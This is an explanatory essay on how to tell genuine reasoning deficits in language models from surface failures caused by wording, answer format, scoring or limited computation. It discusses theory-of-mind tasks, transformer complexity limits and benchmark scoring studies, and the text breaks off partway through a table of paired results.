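# Telling real reasoning deficits from surface failures in language models

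## Why a wrong answer does not show what a model cannot do

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Their developers then train them further to follow instructions and answer questions. Researchers test how well a model reasons by giving it problems with known answers and counting how many it gets right. A model may get a problem wrong because it lacks the ability being tested, which is a reasoning deficit. An answer can also be wrong, or wrongly scored, because of the problem's wording, the required answer format, the scoring method or too little computation. A failure that has some cause other than lack of the tested ability is called a surface failure.

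A story about a bag of popcorn shows why a model's wrong answer is hard to interpret. The story comes from a classic false-belief task, in which the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes. In the usual version, a woman named Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it, so she believes the label, and "chocolate" is the correct answer. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, passed this version. The psychologist Ullman then made the bag transparent in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Sam could now see the popcorn, so the sensible answer was "popcorn", but GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent and "popcorn" zero.

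At least five faults could produce the wrong answer. The model may not track Sam's beliefs at all, and may only have learned that stories of this type end with the word on the label. It may track beliefs but misread a sentence, for instance by failing to conclude from "transparent" that Sam sees the popcorn. It may be biased towards one answer word. Ullman noticed that the label strongly affected the answer when Sam read it at the end of the story. The model also had to complete the sentence at once, so it may have had too little computation to work through the story. And when a model answers in its own words, the scoring can be at fault. A program that accepts only "popcorn" will reject the correct answer "the snack she can see through the plastic".

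Ullman also had the model complete "She loves eating" after a sentence about how delighted Sam is with the bag. This time it favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58 per cent to 36. An earlier version of the paper had reported a wrong answer here too, which Ullman traced to a double space before one sentence of the prompt (the text that the model receives). The extra space, which has no bearing on GPT-3.5's ability to reason about beliefs, was enough to make "chocolate" the favourite at 53 per cent.

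Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. In their version, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". They tested each model 20 times on each of 14 such stories. GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, was right only about 20 per cent of the time. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone can see inside. Adding that Anna looks at the container raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, and adding that she recognises what is inside raised it to about 90. A control sentence of the same length, in which she recognises what the label says, gave only 27 per cent, so the added length explains little of the gain. Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 mostly missed a common-sense step, from looking at an object to recognising it.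 GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent when told that Anna recognises what is inside, so its failures probably had further causes. Both models are long out of date, but the method still works on newer ones.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long addressed this problem by distinguishing competence from performance. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of the language in actual situations. Performance mirrors competence only in an idealised speaker who has no memory limits, never gets distracted and makes no slips. The psychologist Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) and illustrated it with two examples. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate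 the verb, while an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence and performance in a way that avoids the dispute over whether a computer program "knows" anything. Competence is a system's capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions, and performance is how well its behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats can pass an exam without competence, and a student who knows the material may fail from nerves. Like the cheating student, a program that stores a giant table of sums and their answers gets everything in the table right but cannot add. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models watch closely for good performance without competence but seldom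 consider that a competent model may perform badly.

Psychologists who work with infants and animals have had to consider whether a failure reflects missing knowledge or some other limitation, since their subjects cannot explain themselves. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they know nothing of gravity or that they control their hands poorly. Experimenters therefore devised a test that needs no hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating one. Similarly, chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract might be the reason. One project therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone argues that this failure is more informative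 than the failure to speak, because the vocal tract cannot explain it.

A wrong answer may also be due to the answer format. An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and some classifiers confidently label certain meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo. Zhou and Firestone showed such patterns to people and made them choose from the classifier's labels too. People picked the same label as the classifier more often than chance would predict. The classifier's answers had looked bizarre partly because it had no way to answer "none of these".

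### What can lower performance

Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that failure on a test always shows a missing competence. An auxiliary factor is anything outside the tested ability that lowers performance. In language models, they distinguish extra task demands, limits on computation while the model answers, and interference between mechanisms.

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to agreement between subject and verb. She can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. Or she can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, without asking it a question. Hu and Frank compared these methods across several models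 and sets of sentences, and comparing probabilities directly often gave better results. The explicit question requires the model to judge the sentences and report its verdict as a number, which it may do badly even if it tracks agreement well. Millière and Rathkopf count a requirement as an auxiliary demand only if it actually degrades performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test.

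Researchers often disagree about whether a model fails because it lacks the ability being tested or because the task demands something else. In a letter-string analogy, a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' performance drop, and inferred that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did poorly unless they could run code. People have to count too, but they find it easier, particularly if they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

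A model does a bounded amount of computation before each piece of text it produces, and theorists have shown that many step-by-step problems need more than that. A chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, adds computation, so the same model can fail a problem when it must answer at once and solve it when it can write first. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat an internal computation any number of times without writing anything. In the test sentence, someone put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions, the model ranks "jars" above "glow sticks" as the thing that was too big, but with more repetitions the order reverses. The weights, sentence and answer format stay the same, so only the amount of computation can account for the change.

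Mechanistic interference occurs when a model has learned a mechanism that solves a problem, but another process disrupts it. For example, memorised answers can interfere with a general method that a small network has learned for clock arithmetic. Similarly, a bilingual child may struggle in a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude.

GPT-3.5's lean towards "chocolate" could be interference of this kind, and the requirement to answer at once is a limit on computation. When a scorer rejects a correct paraphrase, the model has performed well and the measurement is wrong, so this is not an auxiliary factor.

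Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's success because it used a method that people do not use, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A network that adds by a strange but fully general method can still add. Finding an unfamiliar mechanism inside a model therefore does not by itself show a deficit.

### Does failure on a trivial change settle the matter?

Ullman thinks such failures should count heavily. A machine that answers 100 small multiplications correctly, such as 3 × 7, but fails completely on 213 × 261 has an average above 99 per cent. Yet the one failure suggests that it memorised the small products and never learned a method. Ullman argues that a few failures on trivially altered belief stories should likewise outweigh many successes on the familiar ones. He also favours starting from doubt, because people attribute minds very readily, even to the wind, and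 so are likely to read too much into a fluent machine.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this argument the robustness strategy. It assumes that a model with some capacity should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough. If the model fails on a task of that type, we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good reasoning, but they argue that a failure is evidence that the model lacks the capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it.

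A wrong answer often has a cause other than poor reasoning. For example, language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". They receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the error resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. People make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Few would conclude that these people cannot check a fact. The question resembles a familiar story, so they give the familiar answer. Something similar may happen when a model is given an altered version of a well-known story.

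The same reply applies to the multiplication example. Many people who know long multiplication would fail on 213 × 261 without pencil and paper, so a model's failure is evidence that it cannot multiply only if we know it had room to work through the steps. Ullman similarly concedes that the error on another altered story, in which a cat sits on a box instead of in it, may reflect weak theory of mind, weak understanding of the scene or weak reasoning about spatial relations.

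However, the reply can be abused. With some ingenuity one can find an excuse for any failure, and then nothing could count against a claim of competence. A rival explanation therefore has to make a prediction. If the supposed obstacle caused the failure, the model should succeed once the obstacle is removed. Pi and colleagues tested several explanations this way. If GPT-4 had failed because it did not understand "transparent", clearer wording should have improved its performance, but it did not. The results gave much more support to the explanation that GPT-4 missed the step from looking to recognising.

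Even a successful test does not settle whether theory of mind includes the step from seeing a thing to knowing what it is. If it does, GPT-4 showed a real gap in its theory of mind, and the helpful sentence supplied the missing part. If theory of mind starts only once we know what a character has recognised, the gap is an auxiliary factor. Grzankowski and colleagues call the question of how finely to define a capacity the specificity problem. Experiments alone cannot answer it, but researchers can fix the definition before they run the test. Pi and colleagues took the middle position that the models did more than match patterns but fell short of robust, human-like theory of mind.

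Language models can reason, but it is still an open question what we can learn from a particular failure on a particular kind of problem. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for well over a century. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). This result is hard to reconcile with the broader conclusions some critics draw from reasoning failures. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, for example, told Live Science that a chain of thought is still only text prediction and that the present design of language models has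 about reached its limits (*'Not how you build a digital mind'*, 2026).

### Stating a deficit precisely

"Language models cannot track beliefs" is too vague to test. The claim has to specify a model, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave similar wrong answers about Anna but responded very differently to the same help. It has to specify a family of problems, because GPT-3.5 passed the story with the opaque bag and failed the one with the transparent bag. It also has to specify a computing budget, because more computation can change the answer from "jars" to "glow sticks". A testable version would be that a given model, when it writes no text before its answer, fails on stories in which a character can see the contents of a container because it cannot work out the character's belief.

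We also have to decide what counts as the model. Developers often wrap a language model in software that stores notes, runs tools and calls the model repeatedly. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the whole system can have a capacity that the bare model lacks. Their example is the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which models coordinated badly until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

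A surface failure harms a user who acts on the wrong answer as much as a deficit does, even if another wording would have produced the right one. Users also do not word their questions like benchmark items, and Live Science reports a concern among researchers that benchmarks understate how often models fail in practice. Distinguishing surface failures from deficits matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A clearer prompt, more time to reason or a better scorer may fix a surface failure, while a deficit calls for further training or a different model.

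### Beliefs and implied meaning

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. In its best-known test, from the early 1980s, Wimmer and Perner told children about a boy named Maxi. Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard, but she moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it when he came home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi did not see the move and still believes the chocolate is there. Tasks like this, in which a character misses a change, are called false-belief tasks. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the children aged 3 to 4 answered correctly, compared with 57 per cent of those aged 4 to 6 and 86 per cent of those aged 6 to 9.

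Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond what the words literally say. Suppose you ask about a colleague and hear only that he is always on time. Taken literally, this is praise, but most listeners will gather that the speaker could think of nothing better to say about him.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" sounds odd from a speaker who is certain that Bo went, because such a speaker would normally say "knows". "Thinks" therefore suggests that the belief may be false, so a question about what a character thinks can push a reader or a model towards an answer before the story itself has any influence.

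Researchers have studied both abilities in language models by examining the models' answers and their internal states. For theory of mind, van Duijn and colleagues rate the behavioural evidence as extensive and the evidence from internal states as sparse.

### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text like those in the "strawberry" example. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that change them. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. In the story about Sam, an attention head might carry information from "transparent" to the point where the model has to name the bag's contents.

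At the end of the stack the model gives every possible next token a score, its logit. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of token a, then

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(t)),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. The difference between the logits of two candidate answers is the margin. The sum cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the margin equals the natural logarithm of their ratio. Ullman's 58 per cent for "popcorn" against 36 for "chocolate" gives a margin of ln(0.58/0.36), or about 0.48, if we treat each word as a single token. That is a narrow lead, which makes it less surprising that a double space could reverse it. A plain count of right and wrong answers hides how close the decision was.

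Researchers train a simple classifier called a linear probe to find out what information a hidden state contains. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and compares the result with a threshold. For the Maxi story, researchers would test whether a probe can recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the model, and that a model may hold information it never uses.

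Researchers often evaluate probes and other measures by their AUC, the chance that the measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a model answers three stories correctly and two incorrectly, there are six ways to pair a correct story with an incorrect one. If a confidence score ranks the correct story higher in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

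To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on its internals and observe the effect. Ablation switches off parts of a model, such as a few attention heads, to see which abilities suffer. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input. For example, a researcher could run the model on both bag stories, copy one hidden state from the transparent-bag run into the opaque-bag run, and see whether the answer moves from "chocolate" towards "popcorn". Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. If pushing along the direction that encodes Maxi's belief changes the model's answer from "blue" to "green", that encoding probably helps produce the answer. All of these methods require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers have used them mostly on small models and narrow tasks.

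## What theory proves about a model's limits

Computer scientists can prove some limits on language models without testing them. Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Each layer applies attention and then a small feedforward network to all tokens in parallel, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no extra layers. A model with 80 layers goes through 80 rounds of computation before producing the first word of its answer, whether the prompt has ten lines or a thousand.

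Some problems appear to need more rounds as they grow. Suppose Ada, Bea and Dan are coming to a party, and the host knows two rules. If Ada and Bea come, Cleo comes. If Cleo and Dan come, Eve comes. To find out whether Eve is coming, the host first has to find out whether Cleo is. With a hundred such rules, the host may have to draw 99 conclusions, one after another, before reaching the last.

### The limit on answering at once

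In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this idea precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates in which signals run from the inputs to the output without loops. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path, which have to act one after another. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 on 110011 because four of the inputs are 1.

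TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. In the uniform version, a single simple procedure must produce the circuit for every input length. Without that condition, the class includes some problems that no algorithm can solve.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that uniform TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer that meets three conditions, whatever its weights. It must have a fixed number of layers, its feedforward networks must work within limited memory, and its internal numbers must have O(log n) bits, where n is the number of input tokens. Doubling the length of the prompt then adds only a constant number of bits to each number. If such a transformer answers without first generating intermediate steps, it can solve only problems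 in uniform TC⁰.

The assumption about precision is fairly generous. O(log n) bits are enough to identify any position in the prompt, though not to store a long prompt in one vector. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, however long the prompt is. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond practical use, so higher precision would not remove the limit.

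The general form of the party puzzle, Horn-clause satisfiability, is probably beyond this limit. It belongs to P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and every other problem in P translates easily into it. If a transformer could immediately answer every party puzzle correctly, TC⁰ would contain all of P, so every problem with an efficient algorithm could be solved in a constant number of parallel steps. Theorists consider this very unlikely but have not disproved it, so the result holds only if TC⁰ and P differ. If they do, transformers also cannot immediately solve every system of linear equations.

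In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains why related conjectures are so hard to prove. His example is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026. Proving that P and NP differ would require ruling out every efficient algorithm, including every possible set of weights for a neural network.

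Conjectures about hardness can also turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, implied that many problems have no fast algorithm. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The limits on transformers still hold because they rest on different conjectures.

The limit on one problem from Merrill and Sabharwal's list, computing the permanent, does not depend on an unproven conjecture. The permanent is computed from a table of numbers and can be used to count the ways of assigning workers to jobs when each worker can do only some of the jobs. Allender proved in 1999 that TC⁰ circuits meeting a stricter uniformity condition cannot compute it. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that TC⁰ circuits meeting that condition can still simulate log-precision transformers.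 Together, the two results imply that a log-precision transformer cannot compute the permanent in a single forward pass.

### What writing adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not apply to a model that reads its own output. When a model writes a chain of thought, it runs through all its layers again for each new token. Each pass can use everything the model has written so far, so the text serves as memory for intermediate results. In the party puzzle, the model can write "Cleo comes" and then needs only one more rule to reach Eve.

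How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve, as Zhang (2025) describes in *Comprehension Without Competence*. Intuitively, the model can write down the value of one gate at a time, computing each from the earlier values that feed into it.

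If the number of extra tokens stays fixed as the problem grows, the total depth stays fixed too, and the model remains within TC⁰. Each problem in P has a transformer that can solve it if the number of extra tokens may grow as a power of the input length. This method uses one token per gate, so a circuit with a million gates would take a million tokens, although a cleverer solution might need fewer. In experiments, scores on hard mathematics and science questions have risen as models were allowed more thinking tokens.

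A model can also get around the limit without writing, by repeating its internal computation more often for longer inputs. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, so it does not cover such a model. The experimental model that answered the question about glow sticks and mason jars can repeat its computation in this way.

### Composing two functions

Peng and colleagues also proved that a single transformer layer cannot reliably combine two lookups when the lists are long enough. To name Tom's maternal grandmother, for example, a model has to find his mother and then find her mother, which is mathematically the composition of two functions. The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits separate parties must exchange to solve a problem together.

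Suppose a prompt contains two lists, followed by a question about Tom's grandmother. The first list gives the mothers of several children, including Tom, whose mother is Ruth, Sara, Tess or Una. For each of these four women, the second list names one of four candidates as her mother. For simplicity, each entry is one token, and the model has a single layer.

1. At the last token of the question, the attention heads collect information from both lists at once. The question mentions Tom but not his mother, so what the heads collect from the second list cannot depend on who she is.
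2. The information from the second list must therefore cover all four women. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible versions of this list, and telling them apart takes 8 bits.
3. An attention head computes a weighted average. If it handles d numbers per token, a list contributes d weighted sums and one total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, the list can contribute at most H(d + 1)p bits. One head with d = 1 and p = 3 can receive 6 bits, which allows 64 different contributions.
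4. Since 256 is greater than 64, at least two versions of the second list must make the same contribution. These versions disagree about some woman's mother, say Tess's. If Tess is Tom's mother, the model gives the same answer for both versions, and at least one answer is wrong.

With n women and n candidates, the same reasoning shows that the layer will fail on some input, whatever its weights, whenever H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n. The proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

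However, this affects a large model only when the lists are very long. A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can receive 198,144 bits from the second list, so the argument applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 women. A second layer removes the obstacle in this example, because the first layer can fetch "Tess" and the second can look up her mother. A model with one layer could also overcome it by writing "Tom's mother is Tess" before it answers.

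### Why a short failure needs another explanation

The circuit theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve small instances of a problem it cannot solve in general. The theorem also concerns only perfect solutions, so a model could answer almost every long party puzzle correctly without contradicting it.

Many well-known failures involve problems far too small for these limits to matter. Nezhurina and colleagues told models that Alice has four sisters and one brother, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. Leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, often got it wrong, and their results changed sharply between trivial variations of the problem. A very small circuit can add one to four, so a lack of depth does not explain these errors.

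Theorems about what transformers can do have a different limitation. Li and colleagues show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A trained model may therefore lack an ability that its design allows, and only evidence about that model can show whether it has the ability.

### The "split-brain" claim

Zhang argues that language models can explain rules that their architecture prevents them from applying reliably, and calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. But when Zhang asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly, used the same two numbers as an example, and concluded that 9.90 is greater.

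Zhang gives three causes. A token's vector blends its meanings from many contexts, so "9.11" is partly represented as a date. Feedforward networks store patterns but cannot carry out exact operations. Training to predict text does not connect a procedure's description with its execution.

The mathematics in Zhang's argument supports a much weaker claim than the conclusion. Zhang is right that a standard feedforward network cannot compute x × y exactly for all real numbers, because it can only compute piecewise linear functions. But a model that multiplies 43 by 78 receives a few digits and only has to choose the right tokens.

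Zhang also mistakenly states that multiplication lies outside TC⁰ because carries must pass from one digit to the next. When two numbers are added, a carry reaches a column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check all these possibilities at once. Multiplication also requires adding many rows, which suits threshold gates because they can count. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* cites work that constructs constant-depth threshold circuits even for division and for multiplying a list of numbers.

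Zhang also presents a theorem that training to predict the next token necessarily turns feedforward networks into stores of memorised results. The main text only sketches the proof, and the sketch has gaps. It assumes that attention can only average the vectors it receives, but an attention head also multiplies them by learned matrices, which can turn them in new directions. It also assumes that training ends in memorisation, but the small networks that learned clock arithmetic first memorised answers and later developed a general method.

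The rest of the case comes from experiments, mostly on LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, a finished equation and a sentence about everyday quantities. The model's vectors for the instructions formed a group well apart from those for the other two forms. However, the three forms also differed in wording, which could separate the vectors whatever the model can do. The equations and everyday sentences already contained the results, so the model did not have to calculate anything. The separation also does not show that information cannot pass between the groups.

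In another test, Zhang followed ten additions and ten multiplications through the model's layers. The hidden states gradually became more similar to the final one, which Zhang took as a sign of pattern fitting. But a model that carried out an exact algorithm in stages could show the same gradual change.

Nikankin and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, provide better support. They examined individual neurons in several models and found that the models did arithmetic using many separate rules of thumb instead of one general algorithm. This is evidence about how those models learned to calculate, but it does not show that the architecture rules out a better method.

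Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that takes a description of any TC⁰ circuit in its prompt and evaluates that circuit perfectly on a given input. The architecture therefore allows a transformer to follow a rule stated in its prompt, although the construction does not show that ordinary training produces this ability.

The decimal example has a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the numbers correctly when it worked through the method, so it could apply the rule under at least some conditions. Zhang regards written steps and external tools as ways around the architecture's limits and leaves them out of the analysis. But these models normally work by writing one token after another.

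Zhang expects reasoning models to face similar constraints but did not test this. Researchers can, however, test Zhang's prediction that if models only complete stored patterns, they should handle variations of familiar formats but consistently fail on new ones.

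## Tests that change the wording or the scoring but not the problem

Researchers can learn why a model fails by keeping a problem fixed and changing how they present it or score the answer. They may reword the instructions, relabel the answer options or replace a phrase with an equivalent one. The problem still requires the same reasoning, so a change in the result suggests that something other than reasoning is affecting the score.

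Changing only the wording or format of a prompt has often shifted models' scores substantially. FormatSpread, a tool by Sclar and colleagues, varies only separators, capitalization and spacing, and reports how much a model's scores differ. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks, tested 20 models, and found that the wording affected which models scored best. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored 9 per cent with its worst prompt and 45 points higher with its best.

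### Right answers that the scorer rejects

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, option labels and required reply format but not the questions. Four of the models were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

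Hua and colleagues scored most of the answers in two ways. The first used fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, a program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options (log-likelihood scoring). For questions about stories, it counted the words that the reply shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years". The second used another language model to judge whether the reply matched the reference answer, given the question.

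On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the fixed rules ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template puts the models in the same order.

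Log-likelihood scoring can go wrong, as with one template that requires a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". A model that complies begins with "I", so the probabilities of the bare options at that point may reveal little about its choice. Fixed rules can work well if they allow for different forms of the same answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the program could recognise that two expressions were equal, and the rankings were about as stable as with the judge.

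A judge can make mistakes too, so three students checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For each benchmark, a single model had answered the questions under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, though less so on the story questions, where the students also disagreed more with each other.

Their verdicts also show some sensitivity to wording that the averages hide. For 73 per cent of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was only 52 per cent. Hua and colleagues regard this agreement as high, and the measure is strict, because a single deviating template makes a question count as inconsistent. If each answer had an independent 2.6 per cent chance of deviating, only about 73 per cent of questions would show no deviation, since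 0.974¹² ≈ 0.73. Even so, more than a quarter of the questions had mixed results, and random sampling does not explain this, because the models always chose the most probable next token. The study makes a strong case that poor scoring exaggerated the differences in average accuracy, but wording still changed many individual answers.

### Comparing probabilities instead of asking

In other cases, a model's probabilities reveal more than its written answers do. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Base models are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

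In one comparison, the models either wrote their own answer or chose between fixed answers. Suppose the question is how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. In the forced-choice version, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the intuitive one. The other comparison was between asking a model explicitly and reading its probabilities directly, as in the earlier example of "Every child has studied".

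The models generally did better with the less demanding methods, forced choice and direct comparison of probabilities. Hu and Frank call the difference the demand gap. For most tasks they measure it in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. A model that scores 80 per cent with the less demanding method and 50 per cent with the more demanding one has a gap of ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39.

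Larger models had smaller gaps in number-pattern analogies, word prediction and grammar. For trick questions like the one about the coat, the effect of size was not statistically significant. In the Pythia family of models, the gap on the analogies and trick questions hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through its training. On analogies and word prediction, it performed well earlier in training when tested with the less demanding methods.

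A small model that fails an explicit question may therefore still have the ability. But forced choice can also overstate a model's ability. On the trick questions, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but they much more strongly favoured odd answers that were neither correct nor intuitive. Forced choice therefore scored them as correct on questions where they would seldom have written the correct answer.

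These findings are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues because the two groups tested different kinds of model. Hua and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which can state a correct answer in many forms, so a program that checks only the probabilities of fixed options may miss it. Hu and Frank used base models, for which answering an explicit question was an extra demand, whereas a comparison of probabilities used exactly what they had learned. In both studies, models usually scored higher with the method that required less beyond the ability being tested.

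### Should base models take reasoning tests at all?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that prompting base models and scoring the replies is a poor way to learn about the reasoning of language models in general. A base model is trained to predict likely text, whether or not that text is correct. Even a good textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. If a base model follows "Answer:" with "C" and would go on to explain why C is wrong, it has continued the text sensibly, but a program that reads only "C" records a reasoning error.

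The examples in instruction training consistently show replies that carry out the instruction. A wrong answer from a model with this training is therefore better evidence that it tried and failed than a wrong answer from a base model, whose output may not have been an attempt at the right answer at all. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound.

Short logical arguments illustrate the problem. From "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", it follows that Sam made dinner. Two mechanisms that earlier researchers found in base models can together produce this conclusion without any logic. One selects the name that the text has not repeated, which is Sam. The other copies the words that followed that name before. If the second premise is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow because Sam might have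 made dinner anyway.

Chan and colleagues wrote 7,600 prompts of each kind and gave them to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most models completed most prompts of both kinds as the two mechanisms predict. A few did so less often, but mainly because they garbled the conclusion, for example by writing that Ann had dinner.

The experiment is good evidence that a base model can reach a valid conclusion without following the logic. The mechanisms fail as soon as the pattern and the logic give different answers, so they are not just an unfamiliar way of getting the right answer. However, the experiment does not show that base models cannot reason. The prompts were very short and suited a copying rule, and Chan and colleagues deliberately leave the wider question open. They also accept that researchers can test base models once they find some way to make the models follow instructions.

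Their objection applies to only part of Hu and Frank's study. Predicting a word and preferring a grammatical sentence are close to what a base model learns in training, so its probabilities are a fair measure of these abilities. Using probabilities to score the trick questions and analogies is harder to justify, because nothing in the training favours a correct solution over a likely continuation. Many studies of models' internal mechanisms also use only base models, so their findings may not apply to the models people use.

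### One problem in two versions

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) presents a test built from matched versions of a problem, which are worded differently but have the same correct answer. Each problem describes a line of people. A short one might state that Ivo is in front of Mia, Mia is in front of Raj and Raj is in front of Tess, and then ask whether Ivo is in front of Tess. The sentences appear in random order. The second version rewrites some of them using the opposite phrase, so that "Ivo is in front of Mia" becomes "Mia is behind Ivo", and shuffles the sentences again.

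The number of names doubles from 4 up to 1,024, which gives nine sizes. Jiang and Zhai used 200 pairs of each size, or 1,800 in all. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Qwen3.5 models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no", and "yes" was correct for half of the problems.

On the original versions, GPT-5-mini was right 70.0 per cent of the time, and on the rewritten versions 72.0 per cent. These figures suggest that the wording hardly mattered, but the paired results look quite different:

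| GPT-5-mini | Rewritten version right | Rewritten version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original version right | 54.6% | 15.4% |
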